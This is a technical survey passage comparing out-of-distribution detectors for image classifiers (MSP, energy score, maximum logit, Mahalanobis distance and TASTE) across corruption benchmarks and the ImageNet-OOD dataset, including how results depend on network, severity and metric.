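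### Nineteen kinds of damage to small images

An average over 19 corruptions can hide some that the scores miss completely. *TASTE* (Kozyra and Reinert, 2026) reports each corruption separately for a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and briefly fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. The table gives the AUROC in per cent, sorted by the energy score's AUROC. It includes ODIN, a variant of the MSP that adds temperature scaling and a small shift of every pixel.

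| Corruption | MSP | Energy score | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 70.2 | 73.1 | 47.8 |
| Contrast | 69.5 | 72.1 | 80.2 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 67.5 | 71.0 | 54.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 63.4 | 65.1 | 44.0 |
| Zoom blur | 64.3 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| Spatter | 62.1 | 64.5 | 48.0 |
| Motion blur | 63.0 | 64.1 | 62.4 |
| Fog | 62.2 | 63.6 | 68.8 |
| Frost | 60.9 | 62.8 | 52.8 |
| Speckle noise | 60.6 | 62.1 | 44.4 |
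| Snow | 61.0 | 61.6 | 48.7 |
| Gaussian blur | 61.7 | 61.4 | 64.6 |
| Shot noise | 59.9 | 61.0 | 43.7 |
| Elastic distortion | 60.3 | 60.9 | 57.8 |
| Saturation | 56.7 | 58.9 | 52.6 |
| Defocus blur | 58.0 | 57.6 | 58.6 |
| JPEG compression | 55.1 | 55.8 | 51.3 |
| Pixelation | 54.1 | 54.8 | 50.9 |
| Brightness | 53.2 | 53.9 | 49.3 |
| Average | 61.2 | 62.6 | 55.0 |

The MSP and the energy score do best on impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, and on reduced contrast and frosted-glass blur. Even on these corruptions, they rank about three in ten clean-corrupted pairs in the wrong order. Both scores barely distinguish clean images from those with changed brightness, pixelation or JPEG compression. The general type of corruption is a poor predictor of how easy it is to detect, because blur includes both one of the easiest corruptions and one of the hardest.

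The energy score beats the MSP on 17 of the 19 corruptions, but its average lead is only 1.3 points and its largest is 3.5. Switching to the energy score does not make a missed corruption detectable. Average FPR95 is 91.1% for the MSP and 89.0% for the energy score, compared with 95% for guessing. Both scores are therefore of little use for flagging single images, although the average score over a large batch may still shift.

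ODIN's AUROC is below 50% on all four kinds of noise, so it tends to score noisy images as more in-distribution than clean ones. On the contrast corruption, however, it beats both simpler scores by at least eight points. The experiment does not separate the effects of ODIN's two small changes, the temperature and the pixel shift, so either could be responsible for these results.

Kozyra and Reinert also tested CIFAR-10-P, a companion set of images with gradual changes such as slow rotation and faint noise. The MSP detected Gaussian noise with an AUROC of 63.4% on CIFAR-10-C but only 50.7% on CIFAR-10-P. Rotation was the easiest change to detect in CIFAR-10-P, with AUROCs of 70.1% for the MSP and 73.5% for the energy score. Rotating a picture leaves its colours and most of its textures intact, so the scores probably changed because the objects appeared at angles the network had not learned.

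### Severe damage to ImageNet photographs

The same scores look far more capable in *Expecting The Unexpected*, where Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) introduced BROAD, short for Benchmarking Resilience Over Anomaly Diversity. They built it because most detection research tests only new classes, while a deployed system meets many other kinds of unusual input. BROAD uses ImageNet-1K as the ID data and covers five kinds of shift:

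- new classes, from three existing datasets
- adversarial attacks, which are small pixel changes calculated to make a classifier fail
- synthetic images from two image generators
- corruptions, namely defocus blur, Gaussian noise, snow and brightness, all at severity 5
- photographs that show objects from at least two known classes

Guille-Escuret and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT). They reported each network's accuracy on the corrupted images and the AUROC of each score. All figures are percentages.

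| Network | Images | Accuracy | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Clean | 74.2 | – | – | – |
| ResNet-50 | Brightness | 55.6 | 70.3 | 75.5 | 75.8 |
| ResNet-50 | Snow | 15.6 | 87.6 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Defocus blur | 15.0 | 94.1 | 96.5 | 96.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Gaussian noise | 5.7 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 97.9 |
| ViT | Clean | 85.3 | – | – | – |
| ViT | Brightness | 76.1 | 62.8 | 66.0 | 66.1 |
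| ViT | Snow | 56.8 | 77.1 | 83.2 | 83.5 |
| ViT | Defocus blur | 42.1 | 88.8 | 94.2 | 94.5 |
| ViT | Gaussian noise | 42.9 | 85.7 | 91.0 | 91.2 |

On the ResNet-50, all three scores detect severe blur and noise well. Brightness is the hardest of the four corruptions to detect for both networks, as it was on CIFAR-10-C.

The choice of score matters more here than on CIFAR-10. The maximum logit beats the MSP in all eight comparisons, by 2.5 to 6.2 points. The energy score also beats the maximum logit in all eight, but never by more than about half a point. One possible reason the MSP does worse is that the overall level of the logits falls, which the MSP ignores. The paper does not report the logits needed to confirm this.

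The order reverses on photographs with several known objects. On the ResNet-50, the MSP has an AUROC of 67.5%, the maximum logit 62.8% and the energy score 61.6%. The MSP drops when a photograph contains two known objects, which helps in this test but hurts when such photographs count as ID. A team that switches from the MSP to the energy score to detect more corrupted images may therefore detect fewer of these ambiguous scenes.

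### Damage to the image and damage to the decision

The leading explanation for these results is that image corruption changes logit scores only to the extent that it disturbs the classifier's choice between classes. If a network gave every blurred photograph the same logits as its sharp original, each score would have an AUROC of exactly 50%, however obvious the blur was to a person. Training for robustness pushes a network towards this kind of stability, so when a classifier has learned to withstand a corruption, its scores should also be worse at detecting it.

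BROAD supports the prediction. The ViT loses less accuracy than the ResNet-50 on each of the four corruptions, and all three scores detect each corruption less well on the ViT. Snow lowers the ResNet-50's accuracy by 58.6 points and the ViT's by 28.5, and the MSP detects it with an AUROC of 87.6% on the ResNet-50 and 77.1% on the ViT.

Sorting all eight combinations of network and corruption by lost accuracy gives nearly the same order as sorting them by AUROC:

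| Network and corruption | Accuracy lost (points) | AUROC of the MSP |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, brightness | 9.2 | 62.8% |
| ResNet-50, brightness | 18.6 | 70.3% |
| ViT, snow | 28.5 | 77.1% |
| ViT, Gaussian noise | 42.5 | 85.7% |
| ViT, defocus blur | 43.2 | 88.8% |
| ResNet-50, snow | 58.6 | 87.6% |
| ResNet-50, defocus blur | 59.2 | 94.1% |
| ResNet-50, Gaussian noise | 68.5 | 94.9% |

Only one neighbouring pair is out of order, and this also holds for the maximum logit and the energy score. When Guille-Escuret and colleagues compared only misclassified bright images with correctly classified clean ones, the AUROC of the MSP on the ResNet-50 rose from 70.3% to 92.8%. This rise also fits the explanation.

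Hendrycks and Gimpel's speech experiment suggested the same conclusion, but neither comparison is controlled. Here, the ResNet-50 and the ViT differ in more than robustness, so something else could lower the ViT's scores on corrupted images. A general weakness of its logits is unlikely to be the cause, because on new classes the MSP had an AUROC of 90.6% with the ViT and 67.3% with the ResNet-50.

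That second figure depends partly on ImageNet-O, one of BROAD's three new-class datasets. Its images were selected because a ResNet-50 was confident about them, and the MSP's AUROC there is only 28.6%. On the other two datasets, the ResNet-50 averages 86.6% and the ViT 94.7%. The ViT is still better at detecting new classes but worse at detecting corruption, so upgrading a classifier could improve one kind of detection and weaken the other.

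Lost accuracy does not fully explain how well the MSP detects corrupted images. The ResNet-50 has almost the same accuracy under snow and defocus blur, 15.6% and 15.0%, but the MSP detects blur 6.5 points better. Snow adds bright streaks, and some of their edges may resemble parts of known objects, whereas defocus blur mostly removes detail. That would explain why the network assigns higher confidence to its wrong answers on snowy images, but none of these experiments tested this explanation.

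The scores can also fall before the label changes. If brightness affected the scores of only the 9.2% of images that account for the ViT's lost accuracy, it could change the order of at most 9.2% of the clean-corrupted pairs, and the AUROC could not exceed 59.2%. The actual figures are 62.8% for the MSP and 66.1% for the energy score. This argument is not conclusive, because some images may switch from a wrong label to a right one, in which case the lost accuracy understates the number of changed decisions. Even so, it suggests that many bright images keep their correct label but with a smaller lead over the other classes.

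So a robust classifier can assign the same labels to corrupted images and still show signs of the corruption if its logits change.

A change of image source can be harder to detect than visible damage. As a control for the photographs with several objects, Guille-Escuret and colleagues collected 2,000 photographs from COCO, another large image collection, that each show a single known class, and compared them with ImageNet photographs of the same classes. The two collections differ in camera angle, distance and brightness, but all three scores separated them only slightly better than chance. Each had an AUROC of 53.3% on the ResNet-50, and on the ViT they ranged from 53.2% for the MSP to 56.7% for the energy score.

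### Alterations that raise confidence

If corrupted images score lower because corruption disturbs the classifier's decisions, then images that are unusually easy to classify should score higher than real photographs. BROAD includes pictures of the 1,000 ImageNet classes made by BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet. The ResNet-50 labels 88.6% of them correctly, compared with 74.2% of real photographs. The AUROC of the MSP is 41.4%, so the synthetic pictures usually get higher scores than the real ones.

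The table shows the ResNet-50's results on the generated and attacked images. The attacks are PGD, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that increases the classifier's error, and AutoAttack, a collection of four attacks. Guille-Escuret and colleagues used each attack on both networks and tested whether images made to fool one also affected the other.

| Images | Accuracy | AUROC of the MSP | AUROC of the maximum logit |
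|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN pictures | 88.6% | 41.4% | 42.1% |
| PGD aimed at the ViT | 68.1% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| Stable Diffusion pictures | 47.4% | 69.8% | 73.2% |
| AutoAttack aimed at the ViT | 43.2% | 73.6% | 76.0% |
| AutoAttack aimed at the ResNet-50 | 25.8% | 82.2% | 84.5% |
| PGD aimed at the ResNet-50 | 2.2% | 30.8% | 18.5% |

In the first five rows, detection improves steadily as accuracy falls. The pattern still holds when the four corruptions are added, with one exception of half a point between brightness and the Stable Diffusion pictures. Because the link appears across blur, snow, generated pictures and borrowed attacks, the evidence for it is stronger than the corruptions alone would provide.

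The last row doesn't fit this pattern. PGD attacks on the ResNet-50 make nearly every answer wrong, yet the scores rate the attacked images as more familiar than clean ones. (The 2.2% accuracy comes from the paper's detailed results. Its summary gives 39.3%, which is also a sharp drop.) The maximum logit does even worse than the MSP. PGD keeps altering the image after the predicted label has changed, which can give the wrong class a very large logit. On CIFAR-10, Kozyra and Reinert found an AUROC of 6.0% for the MSP and 7.7% for the energy score under one strong version of this attack.

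A corruption that reduces accuracy therefore lowers a logit score only if it also weakens the evidence for the class the network chooses. Blur and noise tend to do this because they destroy the patterns that produce high logits, much as the familiarity hypothesis would predict. An attacker can instead create those patterns for a different class. Neither the MSP nor the energy score averaged below 50% on any of the 19 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C or the four in BROAD.

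### TASTE and changes that matter to the classifier

A team may want to hear only about changes that affect its classifier. Kozyra and Reinert designed a detector for this purpose, called TASTE (Task-Aware Stein Operators). It combines the classifier with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that has learned what the training images look like. For an input x, it computes

L(x) = Δf(x) + ∇log p(x) · ∇f(x)

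Here f is an output of the classifier, normally the probability of its chosen class, and p is the density of the training data. The gradient ∇f(x) is the direction in which small changes to the input raise that output fastest. The gradient ∇log p(x), which the diffusion model estimates, is the direction in which the input would become more typical of the training data. The term Δf(x) is the sum of the second derivatives of f and measures how the output curves.

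Under mild conditions, L(x) averages to zero over the training distribution p. Its average over a different distribution q is the negative of the average of ∇f(x) · ∇log[q(x)/p(x)] over q. This dot product is large when the distribution shifts in a direction the classifier is sensitive to, and zero when the shift is perpendicular to that direction.

A case in two dimensions makes this concrete. Let the training data follow a standard bell curve centred on (0, 0), and let the task be to predict f(x) = x₂ − x₁. Then Δf is zero, ∇f is (−1, 1) and ∇log p(x) is −x, so L(x) = x₁ − x₂. Now move the data 10 units:

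- Along the diagonal where x₁ and x₂ rise together, the average of L stays at zero. The correct predictions do not change either.
- Along the diagonal where x₁ rises and x₂ falls, the average of L becomes 10√2, or about 14.1, and the correct predictions change by the same amount.

A detector based only on the density p would react equally to both moves, because both take the data 10 units from the centre. Kozyra and Reinert trained a small network on this task and found, as expected, that the signal and the prediction error peaked in the same directions. On handwritten digits, moving a digit around a larger blank canvas changed neither the accuracy nor the signal, while rotating it lowered the accuracy and raised the signal.

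The advantage largely disappears on CIFAR-10-C. TASTE has an average AUROC of 61.9%, between the MSP's 61.2% and the energy score's 62.6%. Its FPR95 of 86.9% is slightly better than theirs. The logit scores may already measure something close to harm, in which case calculating sensitivity explicitly would add little. The estimate from the diffusion model is also imperfect, and Kozyra and Reinert note that their guarantees for whole distributions do not ensure reliable results for single images.

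### Detectors that measure the image

If logit scores miss harmless damage because the final layer discards it, a detector that uses other layers should find it. Guille-Escuret and colleagues tested this with the Mahalanobis distance at different depths of the network. One version used the output of the first block of layers, another used the last layer, and a third averaged the distances over all layers. The table shows AUROC in per cent, with the energy score for comparison.

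| Network | Corruption | First block | Last layer | All layers | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Brightness | 72.7 | 57.0 | 74.0 | 75.8 |
| ResNet-50 | Snow | 88.7 | 78.7 | 91.3 | 94.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Defocus blur | 46.4 | 68.9 | 92.9 | 96.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Gaussian noise | 98.3 | 96.4 | 99.5 | 97.9 |
| ViT | Brightness | 15.4 | 68.6 | 86.3 | 66.1 |
| ViT | Snow | 7.0 | 85.1 | 96.1 | 83.5 |
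| ViT | Defocus blur | 41.0 | 82.3 | 99.7 | 94.5 |
| ViT | Gaussian noise | 62.5 | 97.2 | 100.0 | 91.2 |

On the ViT, the distance over all layers beats the energy score on every corruption, and by 20 points on brightness. The intermediate layers evidently still carry information about the corruption even when the logits show little of it. On the ResNet-50, whose predictions degrade more, the energy score is better on three of the four corruptions. Using the intermediate layers therefore helps more with the classifier that withstands corruption better.

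The first block alone is unreliable. For snow on the ViT, its AUROC is 7.0%, so by this measure snowy images are almost always closer to the training data than clean ones. Flipping the score's sign would raise the AUROC to 93.0%, but an engineer would have to know in advance that snow reverses the score while noise does not.

The distance over all layers detects corruption better but does worse on some other tests. On photographs with several known objects, its AUROC is 26.1% on the ViT and 30.0% on the ResNet-50. For new classes on the ViT, its AUROC is 89.2%, compared with 95.5% for the energy score.

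Kozyra and Reinert found a similar trade-off when they removed the classifier from their detector and kept only the length of the diffusion model's gradient. The table compares this version with the others on CIFAR-10-C and on five ordinary OOD datasets of house numbers, textures and scenes.

| Detector | CIFAR-10-C: AUROC | CIFAR-10-C: FPR95 | Ordinary OOD datasets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 61.2% | 91.1% | 80.3% |
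| Energy score | 62.6% | 89.0% | 85.2% |
| TASTE | 61.9% | 86.9% | 76.5% |
| Diffusion gradient alone | 63.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |

Ignoring the classifier gives the best results on corrupted images by both measures, though an FPR95 of 78.7% is still poor. It also makes the detector worse than guessing on the ordinary datasets.

Two other detectors learn what clean images look like. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) introduced CovariateFlow, which uses a normalising flow, a network that can assign a probability density to its input, to model the fine detail of an image, where sensor faults tend to leave traces. *DisCoPatch* (2025) trains a network to tell real images from imperfect copies made by another network, then judges a new image from a batch of its patches. Its AUROC on ImageNet-C is 95.5%. BROAD's energy-score averages are 91.1% for the ResNet-50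 and 83.8% for the ViT, but they cover only four corruptions at the highest severity, so comparing them with DisCoPatch's result does not show how much better one method is than the other.

All of these methods need more data, computation or access to the classifier than the MSP does. The Mahalanobis distance requires labelled training images and access to the inner layers, and in BROAD it took 17 to 23% more time than an ordinary prediction. CovariateFlow and DisCoPatch each require a separate model trained on clean images. TASTE needs a diffusion model and the classifier's gradients, and on ImageNet it took 122 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 for the MSP. The three logit scores can run alongside any of these detectors with almost no extra computation.

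### Choices that change the result

Gaussian noise appears in all the benchmarks discussed here, and it shows how much depends on the test:

| Test | MSP | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-P, ResNet-18 | 50.7% | 51.1% |
| CIFAR-10-C, ResNet-18 | 63.4% | 65.1% |
| ImageNet at severity 5, ViT | 85.7% | 91.2% |
| ImageNet at severity 5, ResNet-50 | 94.9% | 97.9% |

Researchers could cite the first row to argue that these scores cannot detect noise, or the last row to argue that they hardly need improving.

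Results vary partly because tests use different severities of corruption. BROAD uses only the strongest level, which Guille-Escuret and colleagues chose because classifiers struggle most there and detection matters most. Kozyra and Reinert describe five severities but do not state how their results combine them. Severity also matters in practice, because a monitor that reacts only at severity 5 will detect a lens covered in snow but miss a camera that is starting to lose focus.

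The choice of corruptions explains less of the gap than one might expect. On CIFAR-10-C, the MSP averages 58.9% on BROAD's four types and 61.2% on all 19, so BROAD's types are not easier to detect overall. But leaving brightness out of BROAD would raise the ResNet-50's average from 86.7% to 92.2%. An average over so few types depends heavily on each one, and it does not show how well the score would detect a particular camera fault.

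Scores also vary with the network, with the MSP averaging 86.7% on the ResNet-50 and 78.6% on the ViT. The network may even determine whether ODIN works at all. ODIN reaches 99.0% on Gaussian noise with BROAD's ResNet-50 but only 44.0% with the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C, although ODIN's settings and the noise severity may also differ. Resolution may matter too, because CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide and have little fine detail for blur or compression to remove. None of these studies changed the resolution while keeping everything else the same, so its effect is unknown.

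Finally, the same scores can look better or worse depending on the measure. On CIFAR-10-C, the diffusion gradient leads the energy score by one point of AUROC but by ten points of FPR95. AUPR also depends on how many corrupted images the test contains. Averaging the results of 19 separate tests keeps its chance level at 50%. Pooling all 19 corrupted copies against one clean set would leave AUROC at the average of the separate results, but only 10,000 of the 200,000 images would be clean, so the chance level of AUPR would drop to 5%. If researchers made the corrupted images the positive class instead, even a useless score would have an AUPR of about 95%.

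## Datasets that separate new classes from changed appearance

Most OOD datasets change both classes and appearance, while corruption benchmarks change only appearance. Testing the effect of new classes alone requires photographs that show new classes but otherwise look like the training images. Such a dataset is harder to make because someone has to check that the photographs contain none of the training classes.

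### Building ImageNet-OOD

Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD as a test of this kind for ImageNet-1K classifiers. They took its images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains the 1,000 training classes. Both followed the same collection procedure, so their photographs should differ little in framing, quality or style. Both also take their class names from WordNet, which arranges nouns in a tree from general to specific. Most of the work went into removing classes that might show known objects:

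1. They removed the 1,000 training classes and every class above or below one of them in the tree. "Frozen dessert", for example, includes ice cream, which is a training class.
2. They removed classes under "organism", where the tree is inconsistent. "Herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, but the tree does not connect the two.
3. They compared the remaining classes with the training classes by eye. Checking 5,074 candidates against 1,000 classes would have meant over five million comparisons, so they compared only classes with the same direct parent, such as "oven" and "microwave". That left 13,831 pairs.
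4. They removed classes that a classifier could reasonably treat as unusual members of a known group, like the cat shown to a network that separates dogs from vehicles.
5. They inspected the 1,000 images closest to ImageNet's validation images and dropped lookalikes. Nearly all pictures of an "aqualung", for instance, show a scuba diver, which is a training class.

The finished ImageNet-OOD set has 31,807 images in 637 classes. The classes are mostly tools, clothing, household goods, buildings and food, and none are animals. Results on ImageNet-OOD therefore do not cover unseen animal species, which made up much of the 2022 test where Hendrycks and colleagues found that the maximum logit performed much better than the MSP.

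### Nine detectors on thirteen networks

Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors, including Max-Cosine, ViM, ReAct and ASH-B, on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. Max-Cosine uses the angle between an image's features and each class's weights, ignoring their lengths. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far the features deviate from the directions common in training. ReAct caps unusually large activations. ASH-B, a version of ASH, sets all the activations it keeps to a single value.

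The table shows AUROC in per cent, averaged over the networks. In the first two columns, the ID images are ordinary ImageNet photographs and the OOD images show new classes, either from OpenImage-O, whose photographs come from a different collection, or from ImageNet-OOD. In the last three columns, the ID images are altered images of known classes and the OOD images come from ImageNet-OOD.

| Detector | ImageNet / OpenImage-O | ImageNet / ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-C / ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R / ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-Sketch / ImageNet-OOD |
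|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 55.5 | 48.0 | 46.4 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 52.3 | 40.4 | 41.0 |
| Energy score | 87.6 | 79.9 | 51.5 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 55.4 | 36.3 | 38.0 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 46.4 | 35.9 | 31.8 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 51.5 | 46.2 | 41.8 |
| ReAct | 82.7 | 63.4 | 41.4 | 35.0 | 36.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.0 | 64.8 | 43.6 | 37.8 | 30.7 |
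| Nearest neighbours | 76.0 | 59.3 | 39.7 | 36.9 | 26.3 |

The maximum logit leads the MSP by 3.3 points on OpenImage-O but by only 0.7 on ImageNet-OOD. ASH-B goes from 5.5 points ahead to 0.3 behind, and ViM loses its 4.3-point lead. No detector beats the MSP by even one point on ImageNet-OOD.

Yang and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent progress in detecting new classes came from detecting differences in appearance. They looked at the images on which ViM and ASH-B disagreed most with the MSP. ViM tended to flag pictures that resemble textures, especially on OpenImage-O, and ASH-B tended to flag pictures that contain text.

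Another explanation is that ImageNet-OOD is harder. On NINCO, the maximum logit improved on the MSP mainly for the easier classes, so its lead might shrink on any difficult set. Comparing OpenImage-O with ImageNet-OOD cannot rule this out, because the two sets contain different classes.

### Drawings of known objects against photographs of new ones

On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, every detector in the table falls below 50%, with the MSP falling least, to 48.0% and 46.4%. The detectors therefore usually score a photograph of an unknown gadget as more familiar than a drawing of a known object. This test is harder than OpenOOD's full-spectrum evaluation, which mixes ordinary photographs into the ID data.

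The difference between scores also shows up in false alarms. For each detector, Yang and colleagues set the threshold that flags 75% of ImageNet-OOD and counted how many correctly classified images it also flags:

| Detector | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Maximum logit | 17.8% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
| Energy score | 19.3% | 67.4% | 61.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 59.0% | 91.7% | 80.2% |

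Switching from the MSP to the maximum logit discards almost the same number of correct answers on ordinary photographs, but 12 to 17 more in every hundred on altered ones.

These results could arise because drawings are further from the training data than the new classes are. To check, Yang and colleagues measured each image's distance to its nearest ImageNet image using a separate network, trained without labels on other photographs. They split ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each by this distance and, for each dataset, fitted a straight line to the groups' AUROC. For the energy score, the line started at about 86% for ImageNet-R and about 77% for ImageNet-OOD, and their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. ViM and ReAct showed the same pattern, but for the MSP the intervals overlapped.

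So at equal distances, the energy score was lower for altered images than for new classes. But this result depends on how well the second network measures distance. If its features change more with subject than with style, two images at the same measured distance may not have shifted equally far.

In one photograph, a ResNet-50 recognised an ostrich with a probability near 100%, and the picture's MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct scores were all higher than those of 99% of the images in ImageNet-OOD. After Yang and colleagues zoomed in, the network still recognised the ostrich with 98% probability. The picture's MSP remained higher than that of 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD images, but its energy score exceeded only 83.7% and its ViM score only 61.6%.

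### The same images, with the order reversed

On ordinary ImageNet photographs and ImageNet-OOD, the maximum logit leads by 80.5% to 79.8% in new-class detection. In failure detection on the same images, the MSP leads by 86.9% to 84.1%. A detector should flag the new classes in both tasks, so the difference must come from known objects that the classifier gets wrong. Yang and colleagues split the AUROC accordingly:

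| Higher score expected for | Lower score expected for | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified known images | New classes | 86.9% | 86.3% | 85.4% |
| Misclassified known images | New classes | 54.7% | 61.8% | 62.4% |
| Correctly classified known images | Misclassified known images | 86.4% | 77.7% | 76.2% |

The maximum logit is no better at separating new classes from correctly classified images. It gives higher scores to misclassified images, which helps in one task and hurts in the other.

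In new-class detection, the overall AUROC is an average of the first two rows, weighted by the classifier's accuracy. At 76% accuracy, typical of a ResNet-50, it is 0.76 × 86.9 + 0.24 × 54.7 = 79.2% for the MSP and 80.4% for the maximum logit. The maximum logit scores about half a point lower than the MSP on correctly classified images and 1.7 points higher on misclassified ones.

In failure detection, the detector should also flag misclassified images, so the first and third rows apply instead. If the classifier gets 12,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images wrong, those make up 27% of the images to flag, and the 31,807 new-class images make up the rest. Weighting the two rows by these shares gives averages of 86.8% for the MSP and 84.0% for the maximum logit, close to the reported figures.

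A likely reason is that many misclassified images have two high logits, which lower the MSP but not the maximum logit. Yang and colleagues describe this behaviour of the maximum logit as the opposite of what a user wants when trying to catch failures. It is correct for detecting new classes, though, because a misclassified image still shows a known class.

The MSP's advantage over the maximum logit in failure detection grows when the images of known classes change in appearance. When ImageNet-R replaces ordinary photographs, the MSP scores 76.1% and the maximum logit scores 68.9%.

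### Detectors on untrained networks

A network with random weights has not learned to distinguish ID from OOD images, so Yang and colleagues reasoned that a sound detector should have an AUROC near 50% on such a network, whatever the test images. They tested seven detectors on five untrained ResNet-50s, using ordinary ImageNet photographs as the ID data.

The detectors flagged heavily blurred images but accepted heavily noisy ones, scoring them as more in-distribution than clean photographs. They also tended to accept the drawings and other renditions in ImageNet-R. They stayed near 50% only on ImageNet-OOD. Untrained Wide ResNets gave similar results, as did DenseNets for every detector except ViM.

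Random filters can produce this pattern without any learning. They respond more strongly to sharp local contrast, which noise adds and blur removes, and stronger responses can make the logits larger and more spread out. An AUROC far from 50% on altered images therefore does not prove that a score measures familiarity. The near-chance result on ImageNet-OOD also suggests that its new classes differ little from ImageNet in simple properties such as local contrast.

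The test does not show that trained networks have the same bias, and training reverses two of the three effects. The MSP flagged severe noise on BROAD's trained ResNet-50, and trained classifiers flag ImageNet-R instead of accepting it. Trained networks still flag blurred images, but they may do so for another reason, such as the loss of the parts they have learned to recognise.

### The case for the maximum logit

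Wang, Vaze and Han instead favour "magnitude-aware" scores in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*. These scores, such as the maximum logit and the energy score, depend on the overall size of the features. The researchers motivate their tests with the example of a car's vision system trained in daylight. One detector should flag a bicycle if the system has never learned that class, and another should flag nightfall, when the classes are familiar but accuracy may drop.

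In their large-scale tests, they used ResNet-50s and averaged results over five runs. For changed appearance, they compared ordinary ImageNet photographs with ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R and counted the altered images as OOD. For new classes, they used the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which takes known and new classes from the same collection and grades the new ones by their similarity to the known ones. The tests covered ImageNet classes, bird species, cars and aircraft. The table shows AUROC in per cent from the journal version of the study.

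| OOD images | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 64.63 | 67.92 | 68.05 |
| ImageNet-R | 80.53 | 86.71 | 87.04 |
| New ImageNet classes, easy | 80.16 | 80.28 | 79.76 |
| New ImageNet classes, hard | 75.01 | 75.05 | 74.96 |
| New bird species, easy | 88.11 | 88.29 | 88.81 |
| New bird species, hard | 79.43 | 79.33 | 79.06 |
| New cars, easy | 94.15 | 94.03 | 93.92 |
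| New cars, hard | 82.34 | 82.24 | 82.03 |
| New aircraft, easy | 90.63 | 90.65 | 90.86 |
| New aircraft, hard | 82.55 | 82.55 | 82.82 |

The maximum logit leads the MSP by 3.3 points on ImageNet-C and 6.2 on ImageNet-R, but on the eight sets of new classes they differ by at most 0.2 points. This agrees with the results on ImageNet-OOD, where the two scores also almost tie on new classes from the same source, and the maximum logit also falls more than the MSP when known objects look different. Wang, Vaze and Han count this fall as successful detection, while Yang and colleagues count it as a false alarm.

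The easy bird, car and aircraft sets also help to explain why the maximum logit's lead shrank on ImageNet-OOD. They are easier to detect than OpenImage-O, yet the maximum logit has almost no lead on them. Difficulty alone is therefore unlikely to explain the smaller lead, and the change of image source in OpenImage-O is a better explanation. This evidence is indirect because the networks for birds, cars and aircraft were trained on different and narrower class lists.

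Datasets, training methods and network architectures account for some of the remaining differences. In Wang, Vaze and Han's tests on small images, the maximum logit did better than the MSP at detecting new classes. It led by 0.8 points when a ResNet-18 was trained on six CIFAR-10 classes and used to detect the other four, and by 1.5 points in a similar test on Tiny ImageNet. On six ordinary OOD sets for CIFAR-10, the maximum logit led the MSP by one point after standard training but trailed it by 1.3 after training on blends of two images. The near-tie on large images comes entirely from convolutional networks, whereas the NINCO results on other architectures showed much larger gaps, with the maximum logit ahead in some cases and the MSP in others.

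Recent papers still differ on whether a detector should flag changed appearance. *ClusterMine* (2025) describes an ideal detector as sensitive to new classes and robust to changed appearance, and *COOkeD* treats altered images of known classes as ID. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) instead includes ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R among the shifts that its detector should detect.

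### Outlier-Aware Accuracy

Wang, Vaze and Han recognise that a classifier should ideally classify altered images correctly, not just flag them. They propose Outlier-Aware Accuracy to combine the two aims. At a given threshold, it is the number of accepted images that the classifier labels correctly plus the number of flagged OOD images that it labels wrongly, divided by the total number of images.

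Suppose a test contains 100 clean and 100 blurred photographs. The detector accepts 70 clean and 25 blurred images that the classifier labels correctly, and it flags 45 blurred images that the classifier mislabels. The Outlier-Aware Accuracy is (70 + 25 + 45) / 200, or 0.70. Flagging a correctly classified blurred image does not add to the score.

Averaged over all thresholds, the standard network scored 0.661 with the MSP, 0.658 with the maximum logit and 0.655 with the energy score. The order was the same for networks trained with another loss function. The gaps are tiny, and the average includes impractical thresholds, such as one that flags almost everything. But the ranking fits the failure-detection results on ImageNet-OOD. Even in the study that recommends it, the maximum logit loses its advantage when the measure takes the classifier's answers into account.

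### Grading both kinds of shift

ImageNet-OOD treats every new class as equally new. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that some classes are newer than others, since an "African bush elephant" is hardly new to a network trained on the "African elephant" class. They split CLIP's image features into a subject half and a style half, using pairs of phrases that differed in only one of the two. They then graded ImageNet-21K images from 1 to 8 on subject shift and on style shift, by their distance from the nearest ImageNet-1K image.

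On a ResNet-50, the MSP's AUROC rose by about 5.6 points for each level of semantic shift and fell by about 2.0 for each level of covariate shift. Other detectors, including the Mahalanobis distance and ASH, followed the same pattern. Long and colleagues conclude that an image's subject affects most detectors more than its style does. This conclusion seems to contradict the finding that detectors respond more to changed appearance.

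Part of the disagreement comes from the range of styles. ImageNet-21K consists mostly of photographs much like those in ImageNet-1K, while ImageNet-R contains paintings, embroidery and toys. Long and colleagues generated images in more extreme styles, such as paper cut-outs, and found that many detectors became more likely to flag an image as its style became stranger. Moderate changes in style may thus make a new class harder to detect, while drastic ones may be enough by themselves to get an image flagged.

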